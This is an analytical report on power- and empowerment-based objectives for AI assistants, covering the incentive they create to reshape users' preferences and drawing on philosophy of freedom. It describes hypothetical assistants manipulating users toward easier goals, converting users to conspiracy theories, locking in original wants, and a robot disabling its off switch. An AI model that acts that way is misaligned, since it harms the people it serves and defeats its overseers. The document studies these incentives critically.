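# When an AI Assistant Rewarded for a Person's Power Has Reason to Change What the Person Wants

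## Assistants rewarded for a person's power, and where the person's wants come in

An AI assistant that learns by optimization is trained to raise its score on an objective, a formula that turns what happens into a number. In most designs, the system estimates the person's goals from her behaviour or her ratings, and it scores well when it brings about what the estimate favours. Some researchers have proposed scoring the assistant instead on the person's power, meaning her control over what happens next, or her ability to attain the goals she has or might have. These power objectives derive from empowerment, a measure of how much an animal or a robot can affect its own future, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

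A person's ability to get what she wants depends on both the world and her wants. An assistant can increase that ability by unlocking a door. Under some formulas, it can also raise her measured power by getting her to prefer a door that is already open. Whether a formula rewards this, and how strongly, depends on its mathematical details, and the proposed formulas differ considerably in this respect.

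### Why score power instead of guessing goals

One reason to reward an assistant for a person's power is that it may guess her goals wrong. *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates several doors for a person. It watches her walk, misjudges where she is heading, and opens the wrong door. A robot that maximized her control over her surroundings would open both of the doors that lead somewhere new. It would keep two others shut because one is too small for her and the other leads to a place she can reach anyway.

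They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see her goal. One version guessed the goal from her movements, and a second maximized the number of different situations she could end up in. When the person was trapped at the centre of the grid, guessing between two candidate goals always worked if one of them was the true goal. She reached her goal in only 55% of trials if neither was, and in 50% if every cell was a candidate. The second version got her there every time but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for guessing between two candidates that included the true one. Guessing failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stood waiting beside it, which gave the assistant no new information about her goal. This is decent evidence that a wrong guess can do harm, but it has no bearing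 on whether an assistant would change a person's goals, because the simulated person's goal was fixed and the assistant could only move blocks.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, restate the problem for language models that write code. The assistant suggests a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it but then loses time fixing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. They trained a model to write the predictable stretches and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this model to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

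Training on people's ratings does not obviously protect their power either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines preference models, which stand in for human judges by scoring an assistant's possible replies during training. When the researchers drew many replies and kept the highest-scoring one, it sometimes had the potential to disempower the user, even though harmless alternatives were available. They suggest building empowerment into the training signal.

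The other part of the case is that people's goals can change. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that people may also not know their goals or may act badly by their own standards. They compare a good assistant to a parent who equips a child to make decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome for her. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, call human values tacit, contextual and evolving, and would give an AI system one overriding aim, which is to empower a designated person to guide, correct and control it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and have the assistant form no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It scores the person on a wide range of goals she might have, using a model of how people with each goal would behave.

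In the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that an assistant that supplies power need not know a person's goal, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power. He also argues that the wants that contribute least to power are the most likely to change over the centuries, and that fixing a mistaken version of them in a machine could be disastrous.

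But if goals can change by themselves, the assistant can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The assistant satisfied goals it had helped to produce, so the failure did not come from guessing her goals wrongly. Rewarding the assistant for her power instead of her satisfaction does not by itself remove this problem.

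### The notions behind the formulas

A goal is something a person wants to be the case, such as having milk in the fridge by this evening. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as taking an umbrella if the sky is grey and leaving it at home otherwise. It can also give the probability of each action instead of picking one. Goals shape policies, and a goal-conditioned policy is a model of how a person would act if she had a given goal.

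An expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by how likely each one is. If a bus scores 1 when it is on time and 0 when it is late, and it is on time eight mornings out of ten, its expected score is 0.8.

A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose someone turns a lamp on or leaves it off with equal chance. A neighbour who sees only her window learns one bit about whether she flipped the switch, or nothing if the bulb is dead. A choice among four equally likely options carries two bits. Several power objectives measure a person's influence this way, by how much the later state of the world reveals about what she did.

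An assistant that optimizes over many steps adds up its scores over time, so it can accept a loss today for a larger gain later. Tying a child's shoes takes a minute. Teaching the child to tie them takes ten minutes once but saves a minute every morning after, so it is worthwhile only if the parent counts future mornings. Most power objectives count future steps in this way. Myers and colleagues, for instance, want the assistant to act now so that the person later reaches situations where her actions have more influence.

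### When a change of goals raises the score

An assistant has reason to change what a person wants when three conditions hold together.

1. The score depends on the goals the person actually has, or on behaviour that flows from them.
2. The assistant can influence those goals.
3. The formula counts the result of that influence as a gain.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, draw such situations as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. They use a theorem that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from the decision to that variable and from there to the score. An assistant making a single decision therefore has no incentive to control her goals if its decision can't influence them or its score doesn't depend on them.

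An assistant's score can depend on a person's goals even if the assistant never infers them. The measure that Myers and colleagues use includes only the person's actions and what follows from them, but she acts on what she wants, so changing her wants can still change the score. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this dependence by summing over possible goals, regardless of which ones she has. They also suggest a possible compromise in which the assistant would weight those goals by what it has learned about her, but this would bring the dependence back.

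People's preferences change even without an assistant, so measuring an assistant's influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a null policy, which is an assistant that does nothing. An assistant influences a person's preferences if its behaviour changes the probabilities of how they develop, relative to the null policy. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy under that objective influences the person's preferences. An assistant that talks with someone every day can almost certainly influence their preferences.

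Whether the result counts as a gain depends on the formula and on how far ahead the assistant looks. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he rates every later one at +100. If the objective adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting Bob is the best policy whenever the assistant plans more than two steps ahead. But planning only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait attracts a reader now but makes her trust the site less later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead picks it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

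### Reward, indifference and aversion

An objective rewards a change in a person's goals if the change raises the score, is indifferent to it if the score stays the same, and is averse to it if the score falls. The label depends on both the objective and the change, so the same objective may reward one change in what a person wants and be averse to another.

An assistant that is indifferent to what a person wants can still change it. Suppose an assistant is scored on the number of dishes a person could cook, regardless of her tastes. It stocks the kitchen with cheap staples and suggests recipes for them every day, and after a year her tastes have shifted toward those recipes. The score neither rewarded nor penalized this change. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to control something may still affect it systematically as a side effect. Their approach is therefore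 safe only where the thing in question is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely damage it. They compare this with a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense. I am less ready to assume that tastes and ambitions would be stable over years of conversation with one assistant.

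Changing a person's goals can also be an easy way to get something the score does reward. A person who comes to prefer saving to travelling will have more money and more options in ten years, so a formula that counts options will give a higher score, even if it gives no weight to thrift itself. Cannell accepts that influencing people with clever words towards greater future power is "fairly low hanging fruit". A commenter under his essay described an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday or brainwashing her into pursuing power more hungrily, after which she would gather more resources herself. The commenter could not see how the formula would favour the first option.

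Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth directly than to change what the person wants. That may well be true, but an assistant could do both. He also argued that changing the person's wants would probably serve their long-term interest, because power serves nearly every goal. The commenter disagrees about what matters, holding that the idiosyncratic wants that power does not require determine whether the future is worth having, so losing them is a loss however many options remain.

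An objective that penalized every change in what a person wants would push towards lock-in, where her present goals persist even if she would reject them on reflection. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that optimizes for what its user, Charlie, valued at the start. If Charlie began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later.

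Changing a person's goals is objectionable when the assistant does it to raise its score, or lets it happen as a side effect, in a way she did not agree to and would reject if she understood it. Ordinary teaching and advice change goals too, because someone who learns what a job is really like, or discovers that she enjoys chemistry, may reasonably come to want something else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a good assistant as one that lets values grow through reflection and exploration without manipulating or restricting them. Acceptable and objectionable influence cannot be told apart by mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues show that the same formal model can describe a conversion to conspiracy theories or, under a different interpretation, an influence that most people would welcome.

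### A person and four doors

The following example was invented for this report. A person can go through one of four doors each day. She knows in the morning which one she wants, and she tries that door once.

| Door | Days on which she wants it | How often it opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 90% |
| D | 10% | 90% |

Where the measure is information in bits, all four doors always open, so that where she ends up depends on her choice alone.

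The assistant can do nothing, or it can do one of the following, each at the same cost:

- repair door A, so that it opens 90% of the time like the others;
- make her want only B;
- make her want all four doors equally, each on 25% of days;
- make her want only A.

The repair is the only option that leaves her wants unchanged. Making her want only B gives her simpler wants that are easier to satisfy. Making her want only A simplifies her wants just as much but makes her depend on the worst door. Comparing these two changes therefore separates formulas that reward wants for being easy to satisfy from formulas that reward them for being simple. Making her want all four equally gives her more varied wants, which some measures of influence count as more power.

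## The same problem in the philosophy of freedom

Political philosophers met this problem when they tried to define freedom. If a person is free when nothing stops her from doing what she wants, someone can make her freer by removing an obstacle or by removing the want it blocks. Most philosophers in this debate deny that losing a want makes anyone freer. It is harder to find a definition of freedom that supports this judgment and is acceptable in other respects.

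### Becoming free by wanting less

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1969) distinguished negative from positive liberty. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Positive liberty is being one's own master, so it depends on who or what controls a person's life, not on the size of that area. The problem with wants arises for negative liberty. Only other people can take negative liberty away, so someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air lacks an ability but is not unfree in this sense.

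Berlin describes a person who wants happiness, knowledge or some particular thing and cannot be sure of getting it. A tyrant can threaten her property, imprison her or exile the people she loves. She protects herself by ceasing to care about any of these, so the tyrant can no longer use them to control her. Berlin calls this the retreat to the inner citadel and finds it among Stoics, Buddhist sages and ascetics of many religions. He compares it to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and then learning to want nothing that requires a leg. He also thought the doctrine appealed most when public life seemed hopeless, as in Greece after Macedon defeated the independent democracies, or in the German states after the Thirty Years War.

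Berlin allowed that self-denial may bring integrity or serenity, but he could not see how it enlarges liberty. A man who escapes an enemy by locking himself indoors may be freer than if the enemy had caught him, but he is no freer than if he had beaten the enemy. If losing a desire always made a person freer, the process would end in suicide, since the dead have no desires to frustrate.

For the same reason, Berlin rejected the definition of negative liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, which he attributed to John Stuart Mill. On that definition, a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to give up their original wishes and embrace the life he had designed for them would have liberated them. *Positive and Negative Liberty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a perfectly contented slave, who is free to realize all her desires because she has none that slavery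 frustrates. Some defenders of positive liberty accept that she is free. Nearly everyone else takes the example as proof that the definition is wrong.

The first version of Berlin's lecture, from 1958, explained liberty partly in terms of what a person wants. An anonymous reviewer noticed the difficulty, and Berlin withdrew the wording in his 1969 introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*. There he made a person's negative freedom depend on how many doors are open to her, how far open they are and what they lead to, whether or not she wants to go through them.

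Philip Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, sets this against the view of Thomas Hobbes, who held that a man is free if nothing hinders him from doing what he has a will to do. Hobbes's opponent John Bramhall asked about a man deciding whether to play tennis when someone, unknown to him, has shut the door of the court. Hobbes replied that the shut door is no impediment until the man wants to play. To put the disagreement in terms of probabilities, Pettit multiplies the chance that a person chooses each option by the chance that someone interferes if she does, then adds up the results. For Hobbes, the lower this sum, the more likely it is that she is free.

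In the four-door example, suppose a neighbour is responsible whenever a door fails to open. The sum starts at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. Repairing door A lowers it to 0.10, and so does getting the person to want only B. Berlin requires the chance of interference to be low at each door separately. On his view, changing her wants would not make her freer, because door A would still stay shut half the time.

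### What it costs to count doors

If a measure of freedom ignores what a person wants, it needs another way to determine how much each door adds. Berlin admitted in a footnote to the lecture that possibilities of action cannot be counted like apples. He thought their weight depended partly on how important each one is in a person's plan of life, given her character and circumstances. This is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on her wants again. If someone persuades her to adopt a plan in which the locked doors hardly matter, they count for less in the total.

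Economists have studied what happens if importance plays no part. As Ryan (2012) sets up the problem, there is a finite collection of options, and the task is to rank every set of them by how much freedom of opportunity it offers. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
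- Two options together offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- If a new option joins two sets that both lacked it, their ranking relative to each other does not change.

They proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three is the one that ranks sets by how many options they contain. A ranking is transitive if, whenever one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first also offers at least as much as the third.

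Doors can illustrate the proof, which is short. Door A alone offers as much freedom as door C alone, because neither gives a choice. With B added to both, A and B together offer as much freedom as C and B. Likewise, B alone offers as much as D alone, and with C added to both, B and C offer as much as C and D. So A and B offer as much freedom as C and D, and the same holds for any two pairs. Repeating the argument covers larger sets of equal size. By the second axiom, a pair offers more freedom than a single door, and adding the same doors to each side extends this to larger sets.

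This argument doesn't refer to what the person wants, so no one can raise the count by conditioning her. But adding an option raises the count by the same amount however similar it is to the options she already has. Suppose she can travel only by train, or only in a blue car. The two cases offer equal freedom, since she has no choice in either. By the third axiom, they remain equal if she also gets a red car. A train and a red car therefore offer exactly as much freedom as a blue car and a red car, though most people would say that adding a train to the red car makes a real difference and adding a second car makes hardly any.

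The philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar objection in 1979 to measuring freedom by counting restrictions. Communist Albania suppressed religion but had few traffic lights, while London drivers had to stop at lights all day. A count of restricted acts could therefore rank Albanians as freer than Londoners. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a choice among three dreadful options should not count as equal to a choice among three excellent ones.

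One response is to measure how varied the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares Pattanaik and Xu's count with a ranking based on the range of options in a set, and looks for ways to resolve conflicts between the two. Ranking by range would explain why the train adds more than another car. It does not help with Sen's objection, because three dreadful options can be very different. Someone also has to decide which differences matter, because a difference in colour is trivial to a commuter but perhaps not to a painter.

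The count also doesn't measure how open each door is. In the running example, the person has four doors both before and after door A is repaired, so the repair doesn't raise the count, although cutting a fifth door into the room behind D would.

### Weighting options by wants a person might have

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theorists of negative liberty often define a free person as one whom nobody prevents from doing whatever she *might* desire to do. This suggests weighting options by her possible preferences instead of her actual ones. An option then matters if she could come to want it, and matters more if she could want it strongly.

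Kenneth Arrow gave the idea a formula in 1995, drawing on David Kreps's earlier work on why people like to keep their options open. Someone who does not know what she will want tomorrow has reason to keep several options open today. Let each possible preference *i* have a probability *p*ᵢ and assign each option *x* a utility *u*ᵢ(*x*), meaning a number for how much someone with that preference would value it. The value of a set *S* is then

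V(*S*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × max *u*ᵢ(*x*), with the maximum taken over the options *x* in *S*.

In words, the measure is the average, across the preferences the person might come to have, of how good her best option would be for her. A second car adds little because few of those preferences would make it much better for her than the first. Three dreadful options score badly because she wouldn't be glad of them under any of those preferences. Sen's approach was less tidy, but he too argued that judgements of freedom have to draw on preferences, and his own account refers to the lives that people have reason to value.

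Whether this solves the contented slave's problem depends on how the probabilities are set. Suppose each of the four doors gets equal weight as the one the person might want, and these weights stay fixed. Her freedom is then the average chance of a door opening, which is 0.80. Repairing door A raises it to 0.90, and conditioning her to want only B leaves it at 0.80. But if the weights track what she actually wants, the figure starts at 0.62 and conditioning raises it to 0.90, as much as the repair does. If the probabilities come from a forecast of her future wants, which is a natural reading of Arrow's formula, a tyrant who reliably carries out his plans would raise her score as soon as the forecast took those plans into account.

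Kreps derived the possible preferences from the person's own ranking of sets of options, which seems to leave the matter to her. But many different collections of possible preferences fit the same ranking, and the ranking itself could be a product of the conditioning. For example, a slave who has lost all interest in leaving may see no point in having an unlocked gate.

At the opposite extreme, one could include every conceivable preference with equal weight. Any option that some people might love, others might equally hate, so no option counts more than another and the value of a set depends only on its size. This is equivalent to Pattanaik and Xu's count and has the same faults. The approach is useful only between these extremes, where someone has to choose which preferences to include.

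Some economists would include preferences that a reasonable person could have. Robert Sugden has worked on versions of this proposal, as have Pattanaik and Xu. It handles the red car well, and it keeps the slave's wish to leave in the calculation even after she has lost it. But someone has to decide what is reasonable, and Berlin spent much of his lecture warning against rulers who claim to know what people would want if they were wiser. He thought that overriding a person's wishes for her own good might sometimes be right, but that it was a dangerous confusion to say she had really chosen the result. Weighting her options by preferences she might have is far milder, since nobody forces her to take any of them, but the official who draws up the list still has considerable influence over which of her freedoms count. A broad list that nobody may revise to suit her present wants seems the best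 available compromise, though it will include some options that she is right not to care about.

### The person who holds the doors open

Pettit thinks that Berlin's correction did not go far enough. He developed the argument in his 2009 lecture and published a fuller version in 2011. He starts from the premise that a prisoner cannot free herself by adapting her wishes to her cell. He then imagines a doorkeeper who can close door B at will and without punishment, and who is inclined to do so. If freedom requires only that the doors be open, the person can free herself by flattering him until he likes her. Pettit finds this as absurd as freedom through adaptation, because she is still subject to the doorkeeper's will even if flattery gets her through the door.

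Pettit concludes that there must be no such doorkeeper. The chance of interference at each door must be low whether the doorkeeper is friendly or turns hostile. This is the republican view of freedom, on which a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes with her. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Thorvald indulges her. To be free, she would need legal protection, and enough social and economic security not to depend on his mood.

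The two arguments are less alike than Pettit suggests. Adapting doesn't enable the prisoner to do anything she couldn't do before, whereas successful flattery lets the visitor walk through a door that was closed to her. It is therefore not obviously absurd to say that the visitor has gained some freedom.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer had already answered the republicans along these lines in 2008. Both hold what Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, calls a pure negative view, on which freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nobody physically prevents. They count the combinations of actions open to a person. If the visitor has to flatter the doorkeeper, she can go through door B after flattering him but not without flattering him. She is therefore less free than someone who can do either, and we don't need to define freedom as the absence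 of a doorkeeper to explain why.

This seems right about flattery, but it gives Pettit less than he wants when the doorkeeper is generous and demands nothing. Carter and Kramer can say only that she is less free to the extent that he is likely to change his mind. Pettit's standard has a difficulty too. As Thomas Simpson argued in 2017, any large enough group could overpower anyone if its members agreed to do so, and no constitution can rule that out completely. Neither side supports the idea that the person becomes freer by losing interest in door B.

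### Adapting to a locked door and choosing another

So far the question has been whether a change of wants makes someone freer. Whether the change is objectionable is a separate question, which Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) helps to answer. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox's taste changes without his intending or noticing it, because it is unpleasant to want what one cannot have.

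Elster contrasts adaptation with character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her desires. A Stoic who trains himself to care less about wealth knows what he is doing and why. Elster suggests that character planning tends to make people value more what they can get, whereas adaptation makes them value less what they can't. He also separates adaptation from learning. A villager who tries city life and comes to prefer it will probably still prefer it after returning home. A merely adaptive preference should reverse when the options change back, so one could test for it by restoring the options and seeing whether the old want returns.

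Berlin drew no such line, since he had called the Stoic doctrine itself a form of sour grapes. The two positions are compatible if they concern different questions. The Stoic's new attitude may be entirely his own, and therefore unobjectionable, without adding to what he is free to do. Elster still thought that Berlin's correction went too far in ignoring wants. He proposed that freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that a person is free to do and also autonomously wants to do. Sour grapes do not count, because the fox's new taste is not autonomous.

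This depends heavily on autonomy, which Elster admitted he could not fully define. On John Christman's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it was formed, not on its content. A woman who follows her community's strict religious rules is free in this sense if she knew of other reasonable ways to live and weighed them, but not if her desire to conform came from indoctrination or deceit. By this test, desires produced by the tyrant's conditioning are unfree, but simple or modest wants need not be. The test is hard to apply, because the same desire can pass or fail depending on a history that an outsider may be unable to reconstruct.

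Suppose the person with four doors comes to want only door B. She may have grown tired of finding door A shut, or decided on reflection that she prefers what is behind B, or another person may have manipulated her until she forgot about A. An AI assistant scored only on how often she gets through the door she wants would get the same 90% in all three cases.

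## Rewarding how well people can get what they want

The most direct power objective scores an assistant on how well a person can attain her goals. It relies on a quantity called attainable utility, which is the value of a situation for a given goal. A car in the drive is worth a lot to someone who wants to reach the coast by noon and almost nothing to someone who wants to finish a novel. For a situation *s* and a goal *g*,

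V(*s*, *g*) = the expected total score, by the standards of *g*, of someone who starts in *s* and acts on *g*.

An assistant can raise this number by improving the situation. If *g* stands for whatever the person wants at the time, the assistant can also raise the number by changing what the person wants.

### From robots to people

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used the term for an AI system's own prospects. They had in mind designers who give a robot a slightly wrong objective and notice too late. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, correcting its objective won't bring the equipment back. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot some auxiliary goals alongside its task and penalizes any action that changes how well it could attain them:

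penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

Here Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the best total the robot could expect on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The other term is the same quantity if the robot does nothing for one step. To get the robot's score, the penalty is rescaled, multiplied by a number λ that sets how cautious the robot is, and subtracted from its task reward.

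The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designers care about. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues think this works because goals are correlated, so an action that makes one goal much harder to attain, such as permanently wedging a crate in a corner, tends to affect many others too.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. If the designers are about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch improves the robot's prospects on nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Even with gains penalized, the simplest version of the method failed to prevent this, because it compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which the robot could still disable it, so the penalty was too small. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends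 the method by adjusting λ during operation, with statistical guarantees on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

Heitzig and Potham point out that attainable utility preservation concerns what the agent can do and doesn't measure human capability. To apply the idea to a person's power, the measure has to use her goals, and the assistant has to raise her attainable utility instead of keeping it level, since a penalty on every change would discourage repairing door A as much as breaking it. People also don't act optimally, so a realistic measure needs a goal-conditioned policy, which describes how she would act given each goal.

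Another difference, which causes most of the trouble, is that a person's goals can change while the assistant is working, whereas the robot's auxiliary goals were chosen by its designers and stay fixed. The formula therefore has to specify which of the person's goals count.

### Scoring by later wants or by original wants

At the start, the person with four doors gets through the one she wants on 62% of days (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62). The table gives her score under two rules. The first uses what she wants after the assistant has acted, and the second uses what she originally wanted, even though she now acts on her new wants.

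| What the assistant does | Scored by her later wants | Scored by her original wants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Repairs door A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Makes her want only B | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Makes her want all four equally | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Makes her want only A | 0.50 | 0.35 |

She now tries B every day, but she would originally have wanted it on only one day in ten. B opens on 90% of those days, which gives the 0.09. The 0.16 is based on the assumption that her new want each day is independent of what she would have wanted before.

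Scoring the assistant by what the person wants later rewards two of the three changes and penalizes the third. Making her want only B raises the score exactly as much as repairing door A, so the assistant does whichever is easier, and a few conversations may well take less effort than a repair. Berlin's tyrant, who conditions his subjects to lose their original wishes, could score highly under this rule for the same reason.

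Changing what she wants also changes which repairs are worth making. Once she wants only B, repairing A adds nothing, and improving B from 90% to 99% adds 0.09, ten times the 0.009 it would have added under her original wants. An assistant that can influence her therefore has reason to perfect one door and get her to want it, which is less work than improving all four.

Scoring by original wants penalizes all three changes, so it deters this kind of manipulation. But it also penalizes her own changes of mind. Suppose she tires of door A and decides, after some thought, that she wants only B. Her score by her original wants would fall from 0.62 to 0.09. The assistant gains 0.53 a day if it talks her out of the change, nearly twice the 0.28 it gains from repairing the door. If it has already repaired the door, it gains 0.81 by keeping her from changing her mind. The assistant's incentive to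 lock in her original wants therefore grows as it gets better at serving them.

A third rule, closer to the literal meaning of "attainable", scores how well she *would* do by her original wants if she still acted on them. The score is 0.62 whether or not she has come to want only B, and it is the same whether manipulation or reflection changed her wants. An assistant under this rule has no direct reason to change her wants or to keep them fixed, but its reward also doesn't fall if it changes them by accident.

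### The pull towards easier goals

A goal with more steps offers more chances to fail. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the whole attempt. She attains a one-step goal with probability 0.90, a three-step goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, and a ten-step goal with probability 0.35. Under scoring by later wants, the assistant gains 0.17 by persuading her to replace a three-step goal with a one-step goal. To gain as much by helping with the original goal, it would have to cut her error rate at each step from 10% to about 3.5%.

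Carroll and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that a system optimized to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same incentive in recommender systems, which gain from moving users towards preferences that are easier for the systems to satisfy. Those preferences may not be easy for the person to satisfy. An assistant that is good at choosing music and bad at finding jobs would benefit if its user cared more about playlists and less about her career.

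The reward pushes towards easier goals, and towards simpler ones only when simplicity makes them easier. Wanting only A is as simple as wanting only B, but it lowers her score from 0.62 to 0.50 because that door is unreliable. In ordinary life simpler goals are often easier, since an ambitious plan usually has more parts that can go wrong.

The assistant's incentive to steer her toward easier goals may weaken or reverse if the score also counts how much she cares about a goal. If she values finishing the three-step project at least 24% more than finishing the one-step errand, the project has the higher expected score. But the assistant could then also raise its score by making her want something easy very intensely. Counting how much she cares also requires a common scale for the strength of her wants before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their example of Bob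 and the conspiracy theories depends on the numbers they gave his ratings, and it is not obvious how to measure such numbers in a real person.

### Eight ways to score someone whose preferences change

There are several other options besides later and original wants. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in a formal model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and one rule for scoring what happens. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes anything in her that affects how she rates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The assistant's actions can change both the situation and the cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own scoring rule.

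Any of these rules can score any moment, including moments when the person has different preferences. Bob's original preferences, for example, can score what the assistant shows him after his conversion. If no policy is best by every scoring rule the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, and the designers have to decide which rules count. According to the paper, a single formula that treats preferences as one more fact about the world either amounts to scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment or leaves the decision open.

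| Objective | Preferences that do the scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Rewards moving her to preferences that give higher scores |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Rewards winning her over by the end, whatever she thought before |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Rewards lock-in, and sometimes other changes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the assistant | Gives up on helping her improve on that course; some bad influence remains |
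| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, with a ban on altering how they develop | May permit little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Rewards influence that pays at once; less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Requires them to know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

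Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles final or myopic reward, because people rate a reply after reading it.

For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is predictable and irreversible. If her long-run average score after the change exceeds the best average possible without it, then every best policy changes her preferences once the assistant plans far enough ahead. In the four-door example, if nobody can repair door A, making her want only B adds 0.28 to each day's score from then on. Even if persuading her loses as much reward as ten successful days would bring, the assistant makes up the loss in 36 days. If it can repair A for the same loss, the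 averages are equal and the theorem does not apply. The incentive to change what she wants therefore depends partly on how hard it is to improve her circumstances.

Final reward gives the assistant even more freedom, because her earlier objections don't affect the score. It could leave the doors alone and persuade her on the last day that she had never much wanted to go through A on the days when it stuck. That would raise her score to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, more than the 0.90 from the repair. This is what Elster calls sour grapes, except that the assistant causes the change in preference deliberately.

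Under initial reward, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later happens to lose interest, the best policy is to convert him again. Measuring his preferences again periodically might not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask to stay as he is. Initial reward can also push someone away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He would not pursue it on his own, but the assistant can motivate him. Once he is a poet he hates it, and the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved. So an assistant scored by a person's original wants may still change them, though the four-door example alone might suggest otherwise.

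It also depends on measuring the original wants correctly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) questions the common practice of collecting people's moral judgements in one session and treating them as a stable target, because the judgements may change over time. Carroll and colleagues add that current techniques for learning preferences also pick up hunger, passing moods and mistakes. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and an assistant could mistake that for lasting indifference to breakfast.

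Natural shifts reward does better on the four doors. If the person would have kept wanting A without the assistant, making her want only B still scores 0.09. If she would have come to want only B on her own, the score is based on that new want, and the assistant scores lower if it holds her back. This approach is related to Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives. However, the reward requires a forecast of her life without the assistant, and it gives no credit for helping her outgrow a bad habit she would otherwise have kept. It also doesn't help the reluctant poet if his ambition would have lasted.

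Constrained real-time reward forbids the assistant from changing how her preferences would have developed. This rules out making her want only B, but it might also rule out repairing door A. If she has half given up on A because it sticks, repairing it could revive her interest, which is also a forbidden change. Myopic reward has a similar drawback. If persuasion and repairs both take effect the next day, an assistant that looks only one day ahead has no reason to attempt either.

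### The cost of satisfying every possible self

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if it does at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. A qualifying policy may still influence the person's preferences. Among the policies that qualify, the assistant looks for one that it cannot improve according to one set of preferences without making it worse according to another.

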